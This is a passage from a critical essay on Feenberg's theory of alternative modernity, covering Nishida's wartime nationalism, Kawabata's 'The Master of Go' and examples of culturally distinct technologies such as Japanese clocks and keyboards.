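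By the spring of 1945 Nishida was comparing Japan to the ancient Jews instead. In his last completed essay he wrote that they lost their kingdom to Babylon but kept their "spiritual self-confidence" and created a world religion. He also cited the prophet Jeremiah's warning that Nebuchadnezzar, their conqueror, was a servant of God too. In a letter that May to D. T. Suzuki, the writer on Zen, he said that a nation which bases its self-confidence on military power perishes when that power does. Feenberg thinks the Jewish example finally separates cultural achievement from conquest, so that Japan could lose the war and still contribute to the world from inside an order that others controlled. Nishida died on 7 June, two months before Japan surrendered.

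### How much did Nishida support the war?

Feenberg takes a middle position. He considers Nishida's nationalism cultural rather than military, and contrasts him with Martin Heidegger, who held office under the Nazis and spoke their official language. But he thinks Nishida hoped until near the end of the war that it would make Japan the centre of a new cultural sphere, and apparently supported the war in China. In the later essay, Feenberg writes that Nishida's attempts to give nationalist slogans a better meaning "lent backhanded support to an imperialistic system".

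Others are much harsher. Harootunian and Tetsuo Najita, in a passage that Arisaka quotes, say that "no group helped defend the state more consistently and enthusiastically" than the Kyoto philosophers. Pierre Lavelle places Nishida among the moderate ultra-nationalists around Konoe Fumimaro, three times prime minister and a former student of Nishida's. Nishida condemned imperialism in print, but Lavelle gives this little weight because even the military used anti-imperialist language at the time. Feenberg objects that Lavelle removes an ambiguity that Nishida seems to have intended. Still, Lavelle is right that such statements prove little on their own, so a defence of Nishida needs evidence from outside his public writings.

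*Nishida and the Question of Nationalism* (Yusa, 1991) uses Nishida's letters, along with diaries, as evidence of his political views. When young officers attempted a coup in 1936, Nishida called it "cruel violence" and feared that the military would take control of Japan. He told Konoe in 1937 that Eastern thought was not a denial of reason, and he objected to thought control in a meeting with the education minister. Ultranationalists targeted him for his Western learning. The request for the 1943 paper outraged him at first, and he agreed only because he hoped to influence the military. The philosopher Ueda Shizuteru similarly defends the published work, describing a "tug-of-war over meaning" between Nishida and the army for words such as "the Imperial Way".

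The letters are good evidence that Nishida despised the militarists, but weaker evidence that he opposed the empire. In March 1945 he blamed "arrogant and reckless hicks" for Japan's ruin and called the Japanese an excellent people with rotten leaders. He was complaining about what militarism had done to Japan, and none of the letters Yusa quotes mentions what it had done to the Chinese or Koreans. A philosopher in a tug-of-war over a slogan can reclaim it only if readers notice the new meaning, and the officials who commissioned the 1943 paper could not understand it.

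Nishida's defenders also cite his universalism, since he wanted a world in which every nation had a place. Arisaka replies that universalism has a "double edge", because European empires also claimed to bring universal truths to backward peoples, and Japan used the same argument when it promised to liberate Asia. She thinks Nishida went wrong in identifying absolute nothingness, the most universal idea in his philosophy, with one particular state. If Japan was "empty", then by definition it could not be an oppressor, whatever its army did. Yet his own theory gives Japan no such privilege, because absolute nothingness realises itself everywhere. Arisaka thinks he could more consistently have used the idea to criticise the Imperial House.

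Arisaka's argument is convincing, and Feenberg also finds "no clear logical connection" between Nishida's claims about Japan and his conception of global unity. Ōsaki concludes that calling a modernity "alternative" does not make it less imperial, and that the phrase "alternative modernity," which Feenberg uses as his title, can become a slogan that hides the same relations of power.

### What Feenberg keeps

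Feenberg wants to remove the nationalism, which he calls an "excrescence", and keep the theory of world culture. But Nishida's claims about emptiness were also his account of what Japan in particular would contribute. Without them, the theory predicts that cultures will shape modern life together, but explains little about how a Japanese modernity would differ from a Western one.

Feenberg still finds part of Nishida's argument useful. In his 2019 preface, he credits Japanese thinkers with refusing to regard their culture as backward and with anticipating later Western criticism of the idea of a "pure" rationality untouched by culture. He also sees a parallel between Nishida's idea of a world culture and modern technology, to which many nations contribute inventions without losing their differences.

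Feenberg admits, however, that Nishida "misses the technological implications of his approach". Nishida came close to them when he wrote that "culture includes technique" and that people create themselves in creating things, but he did not connect these remarks with his theory of how cultures meet. Arisaka notes in her introduction that it was his student Miki Kiyoshi who developed an extended theory of technology. Nishida argued that science could take on a new meaning in Japan, but Feenberg quotes no passage in which he names a machine that the Japanese would build differently as a result.

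## Can technology itself follow different cultural paths? The Master of Go and later examples

After discussing Nishida, Feenberg uses the board game Go as an example of a rational system with a distinctively Japanese form. Chapter 9 of *Alternative Modernity* discusses *The Master of Go*, a novel Kawabata Yasunari published in the early 1950s about a championship match he had covered as a newspaper reporter in 1938.

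In a 1994 version of the chapter, Feenberg explains that games are a good example of formal rationality. Like a market or a court of law, a game has explicit rules and exact measures, and treats its participants as equals whatever their standing outside it. Defenders of modern institutions praise these features as neutral, in contrast to biased traditions. Feenberg wants to show that these features can favour one culture over another. If this is true even of Go, where nobody can dispute who won, it might also be true of machines.

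The Japanese had played Go for centuries before they met the modern West, so formal rationality was not a Western import. Feenberg thinks every culture has some formally rational activities. People in modern societies were the first to free these activities from the rituals and ranks that used to surround them.

### The match of 1938

Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. The stones never move, but a player captures a stone or group by occupying all the empty points next to it. Whoever surrounds more territory and stones wins. The board is so large that fights begin in several places, and players often leave one unfinished to deal with another. A player in difficulty can make a threat elsewhere, which the opponent has to answer before they both return to the main fight.

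In Japan, Go was also a "Way", a discipline for improving oneself, like the martial arts. The ideal player forgot himself and responded to the whole board. Each player tried to win, but together they produced a pattern of stones that people admired for its beauty, and a player needed a strong opponent to make a good one. Feenberg compares this with bullfighting, where the matador means to kill the bull, but a new style that involved shooting it would be ridiculous.

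The old Master, Honinbō Shūsai, had dominated Go for a generation. By custom he could decide when sessions took place and how long they lasted. The newspaper that sponsored the 1938 match replaced this custom with a contract. Each player had 40 hours to think about his moves, and the organisers kept both men away from anyone who might advise them. The player making the last move of the day wrote it on a card and sealed it in an envelope, so that neither player could use the night as extra thinking time. The organisers took the time limits and the sealed moves from Western chess.

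The match lasted almost six months, with a break when the Master fell ill. His challenger, whom Kawabata calls Otaké, was running short of time when a fight began in the centre that seemed likely to decide the game. Otaké sealed move 121. When the referees opened the envelope at the next session, they found he had played far from the fight, near the top of the board, where the Master had to reply. The players then went back to the centre, and the Master soon made the mistake that lost him the game.

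Move 121 broke no rule and would have been ordinary at another moment, but the Master was convinced that Otaké had played it to get a night to think about the centre. If he was right, the move was a clever use of the clock under the newspaper's rules, but under the old etiquette it showed contempt for an opponent and spoiled what the two men were making together. Kawabata compares the game to a painting "smeared black at the moment of highest tension". Feenberg concludes that the players were "in effect playing different games".

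Kawabata never settles what Otaké intended, and Feenberg also left the question open in 1994. But in *Rational Play?*, Feenberg (2016) states as fact that Otaké sealed the move to gain time, and adds that the inferior player won. The earlier reading is fairer to Otaké and is enough for the argument, because the same legal move means something different under each set of customs, whatever he intended.

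The old customs could be exploited too. Kawabata's narrator reports that the Master avoided playing Otaké's teacher, who might have beaten him, and that people suspected one of his disciples of whispering the winning move to him in an earlier match. A player who can end a session when he likes can give himself a night to think. These stories are hard to reconcile with Feenberg's claim that the Master's position was too visible for him to abuse his power.

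### From the game to a Japanese modernity

Feenberg's argument can be set out in five steps.

1. A formally rational system has several dimensions. Go makes the players equal opponents, but it also makes them depend on each other, because neither can produce a game alone.
2. Traditional Japanese play developed the joint making of a pattern, while modern play develops the fair contest.
3. Neither way of playing is more rational, since both follow from the structure of the game.
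4. Technologies, markets and elections are rational systems that resemble Go.
5. Different cultures can therefore develop them differently, and a society could be modern without being Western.

Go clearly needs cooperation as well as conflict, but its rules count only territory and captured stones, not beauty. Feenberg answers that beauty in Go is more than a matter of taste because it comes from the logic of the moves, and that mathematical and technical systems have the same kind of beauty. This is plausible, but if the best moves also make the most beautiful game, a player who cares only about winning has good reason to look for them, and playing to win is closer to playing for beauty than Feenberg suggests.

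It is also doubtful that they represent Japan and the West. The new rules suited a Japanese newspaper that wanted readers, and Western chess players once played without clocks too. The match may show an art turning into a commercial sport, which could happen anywhere.

Kawabata is not an impartial witness either. Carriere's *Writing as Tea Ceremony* describes a man who found contemporary Japan vulgar and wrote novels to warn against Western intrusions, so he had reason to exaggerate the contrast. Carriere accepts Feenberg's account of Go as a Way and applies it to Kawabata's own fiction, but questions how "alternative" Kawabata's modernism is, since Yeats and Eliot also wrote symbolically about culture and the spirit. This objection weakens the argument less, because it concerns literary modernism and Feenberg is writing about modern society.

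Feenberg is more convincing when he denies that modern play is more rational. A player who wins by getting an extra night to think has relied on something as external to Go as respect for age. However, this advantage came from a fault in one rule, and the organisers could have looked for a better rule without returning to the old etiquette. Equal conditions also help people find out who plays better. Whether that matters more than courtesy is a question of values, and Feenberg is right that we cannot decide it from the rules of Go.

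In the 2016 essay, Feenberg compares Otaké's victory with that of AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing program, which had just beaten the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. He thinks both matches show what happens when people reduce a game to winning. But AlphaGo won by playing better moves and did not need to exploit the clock. This counts in its favour by his own standard from 1994, the best possible sequence of moves.

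The step from Go to technology is the weakest part of Feenberg's argument. In the 1938 match the board, the stones and the rules stayed the same, and only the arrangements around them changed. The industrial equivalent would be a Japanese factory that used the same machines as an American one but organised the work differently. Japanese managers may well do this, but Feenberg's argument requires the machines to differ too.

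Players can also keep a game unchanged for as long as they agree to, but a manufacturer has competitors who need not agree. Even in the novel, the old way of playing loses once one player stops observing it. Feenberg writes only that "perhaps" modern technology has layers of cultural meaning like those of Go.

Feenberg is encouraged by the novel itself. Novels came to Japan from the West, yet Kawabata used the form, with techniques from his own culture, to criticise Western modernity. Feenberg sees no reason why the Japanese could not adapt other imports in the same way. But most machines, unlike novels, have to be compatible with others to succeed.

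### Place in everyday life

Feenberg bases his case on what he calls cultural forms, ways of relating to the world that can outlast the institutions in which they first appeared. He does not rely on differences in food, religion or family customs, because he thinks modernization erases or absorbs them, so that a country can keep its cooking while its factories become like everyone else's. The idea of cultural forms comes from Friedrich Nietzsche, who on Feenberg's reading would find the same Judeo-Christian form in capitalism, socialism and democracy.

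In Feenberg's view, the Japanese form is place. Nishida's term corresponds to the everyday habit of finding one's position in a group before acting. Japanese speakers choose pronouns, verb forms and forms of address according to age, gender and status, and some grammar books print separate male and female versions of the same dialogue. Feenberg says that Japanese people arriving in the West can feel inhibited in English or French because these languages give them no obvious way to mark their place. Traditional Go players showed a similar attitude when they tried to do what the position required.

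This can easily sound like praise for knowing one's place. The anthropologist Nakane Chie attributed Japan's success to its "vertical society", in which relations between superiors and subordinates hold groups together. Critics such as Peter Dale, in *The Myth of Japanese Uniqueness* (1986), objected that such theories appeal to culture to justify submission to authority. Feenberg takes the charge seriously and thanks Dale in the preface to *Alternative Modernity*.

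Feenberg replies that place covers much more than rank. Formal speech has survived although social distinctions have softened. Companies and government offices spend much time building agreement through discussion. When this works, it restricts managers as well as staff. The Japanese also assert themselves, but with more regard to their position. He therefore thinks the habit of place could survive without the old authority.

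The reply shows that place and obedience are different ideas, but not that either exists without the other in practice. Feenberg accepts that male and female speech reflects a gender hierarchy, and he gives no example of a Japanese institution that lost its hierarchy and kept its sense of place. The grammar of polite speech also does not show how a machine would differ.

Feenberg's economic evidence has aged badly. He cites Ronald Dore's *Taking Japan Seriously* (1987) for the view that ideals of service, quality and belonging made Japanese workers unusually effective, and he calls Japan "the most advanced capitalist country". Both judgements date from the boom of the 1980s or soon after. The boom collapsed at the start of the 1990s and growth stayed weak for years, though Japanese culture can hardly have changed so fast. If these ideals explain the boom, they should also help explain the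 slump. Feenberg did criticise the Japanese model, but for its politics, where he thought conformism and deference still did harm.

### Tatami floors and a national anthem

Feenberg discusses actual technologies in his 2003 essay *Technology in a Global World*. When the Mitsui family opened Mitsukoshi, a Western-style department store, they covered the floors with tatami, the traditional straw matting. Customers had to leave their shoes at the entrance and put on slippers. As the crowds grew, the system broke down, and one day the staff misplaced 500 shoes. The store eventually put in wooden floors.

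Feenberg uses the story to illustrate "branching", in which nations develop separate lines of design. Neither kind of floor was technically superior, and each suited a different way of life. When the two came together in one shop, however, the Western design prevailed because Western shopping required Western floors. The story is good evidence that designs can differ between cultures, but it gives little reason to think the differences last.

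Japan's national anthem is an example of what Feenberg calls "layering", in which one design combines the demands of several traditions. A British bandmaster set a Japanese poem to music in 1870, but people found the result almost impossible to sing. The navy then asked court musicians for a tune, and they supplied one for a traditional ensemble. Such an ensemble was impractical on a ship, so a German bandmaster arranged the tune for a Western band in 1880. Feenberg insists that this was not a compromise, because the anthem sounds Japanese even when a brass band plays it. Good engineers can likewise find one design that meets each of several demands better.

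The 1995 book already contained these ideas, at least in outline. In his notes, Feenberg traces layering to chapter 9. He traces a related distinction to page 225, where he used the term "expressive" for design that expresses a national culture and "system congruent" for design that fits an existing technical system. The concluding chapter has a section called "Types of Design".

The distinction matters because of Feenberg's account of the world market in parts. A traditional Japanese house, its mats and its bedding fitted together only loosely, so craftsmen could follow custom in making each. But an electrical appliance has to match existing sockets and wires. Manufacturers everywhere now buy standard gears, cables and chips, in sizes and types set by the countries that first produced them. Feenberg writes that globalization tends to "push cultural constraints to the side, if not to eliminate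 them altogether".

Standard parts of a technology can reflect the culture of the people who designed them. Feenberg's example is the keyboard, which seems neutral to Westerners. He argues that if the Japanese had invented the computer, they would probably have begun with graphical or voice input, because their writing uses thousands of characters. Instead they had to adapt the keyboard to Japanese. This is convincing evidence of cultural bias in a central technology, and it also shows how hard such a bias is to remove once other countries have built on that technology.

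Feenberg thinks influence can also run the other way. He cites O-Young Lee's *Smaller Is Better*, which connects Japanese microelectronics with an old taste for small things, such as bonsai and haiku. The Japanese turned the flat Chinese fan into a folding one and exported it to China, and later did much the same with American radios and video recorders. In the interview *Technology, culture and critical theory* (Feenberg and McCarthy, 2023), he adds the example of the fax machine, which Japanese companies made small and cheap.

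But one could pick examples this way to fit almost any national character. Swiss watchmakers also liked small mechanisms, and manufacturers have commercial reasons to make radios portable. Feenberg gives a better explanation for the fax machine in the 2003 essay, where he links its early success in Japan to the writing system. A fax machine sends a handwritten page as easily in Japanese as in English, whereas Japanese was harder than English to type on a typewriter.

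Even if Lee is right, anyone can now buy small components, so the taste for miniatures would have changed technology worldwide without giving Japan a technology of its own. This is much less than Feenberg hoped for in 1994, when he wondered how far Japan would transform its Western technical heritage as it became less dependent on the Western model.

It is also compatible with a more modest theory. Liederbach, in *Ex oriente lux?* (2019), argues that there are many modernities, but that strictly speaking they are "culturally inflected variations of Western modernity". Non-Western societies combine their own moral traditions with Western ideas such as freedom and equality. Liederbach is writing about philosophy, not machines, but the anthem fits this description well, since Feenberg says that the idea of a national anthem is Western.

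### Clocks that kept Japanese hours

The best example of a machine that followed a different cultural path is the European mechanical clock in Japan, which the philosopher Murata Junichi describes in *Creativity of Technology*. The Japanese divided day and night into hours separately, so an hour of daylight was longer in summer than in winter. From the seventeenth century, artisans rebuilt the clocks to match. Some had interchangeable faces with different spacing between the hours, and others had weights that the owner adjusted at sunrise and sunset.

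In China, by contrast, emperors collected thousands of European clocks and treated them mainly as ornaments and toys. The Chinese found a new use for the clocks, but Feenberg's argument depends on changes to the mechanism itself, which the Japanese made. Japanese clocks did exactly what their owners wanted, so they were not a backward version of European ones. They became useless only when the government adopted Western time after 1868, and people then abandoned them.

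Murata tells a different story about the telegraph and the railway, which the new government introduced in the early 1870s. Japan had no urgent need for either, and their financial results were disappointing. People welcomed them largely as demonstrations of Western civilisation. Still, few imported machines worked well until local engineers and artisans had adapted them. Tanaka Hisashige, one of the most famous makers of clockwork and automata, advised on steam engines and guns, then founded a machine-making firm that later became part of Toshiba.

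Murata concludes that modernity always combines modern and traditional elements, so there are several modernities. His support for Feenberg is not wholly independent, because he cites Feenberg and builds on Nishida. But his account of the clocks comes from historians of technology who had no stake in Feenberg's theory, and anyone can inspect the changes to the mechanism.

Murata is also more hopeful about the trade in parts. Both men draw on the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg, but Feenberg emphasises the constraints that standard parts impose, while Murata emphasises the makers of parts and machines who adapt inventions to their users. He cites the mountain bike, whose design has kept changing partly because Taiwanese manufacturers can supply new components when American and British firms ask for them. Parts makers can evidently widen the choice of designs when they respond to orders,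 but the customers in this example were Western companies that wanted a better bicycle for the Western market.

In the 2023 interview, Feenberg accepts that a global civilisation based on machines "makes sense", provided that many cultures contribute to it. He expects local values to enter technology partly through public protest, which will take different forms in different places. McCarthy points out that states are competing to develop different kinds of internet. This would be a better test of branching than folding fans, because it concerns the structure of a technology that is central today, though government policy might explain the differences as well as culture does. Feenberg replies that some countries may use the internet to stir up nationalism, but does not say whether they would build it differently.
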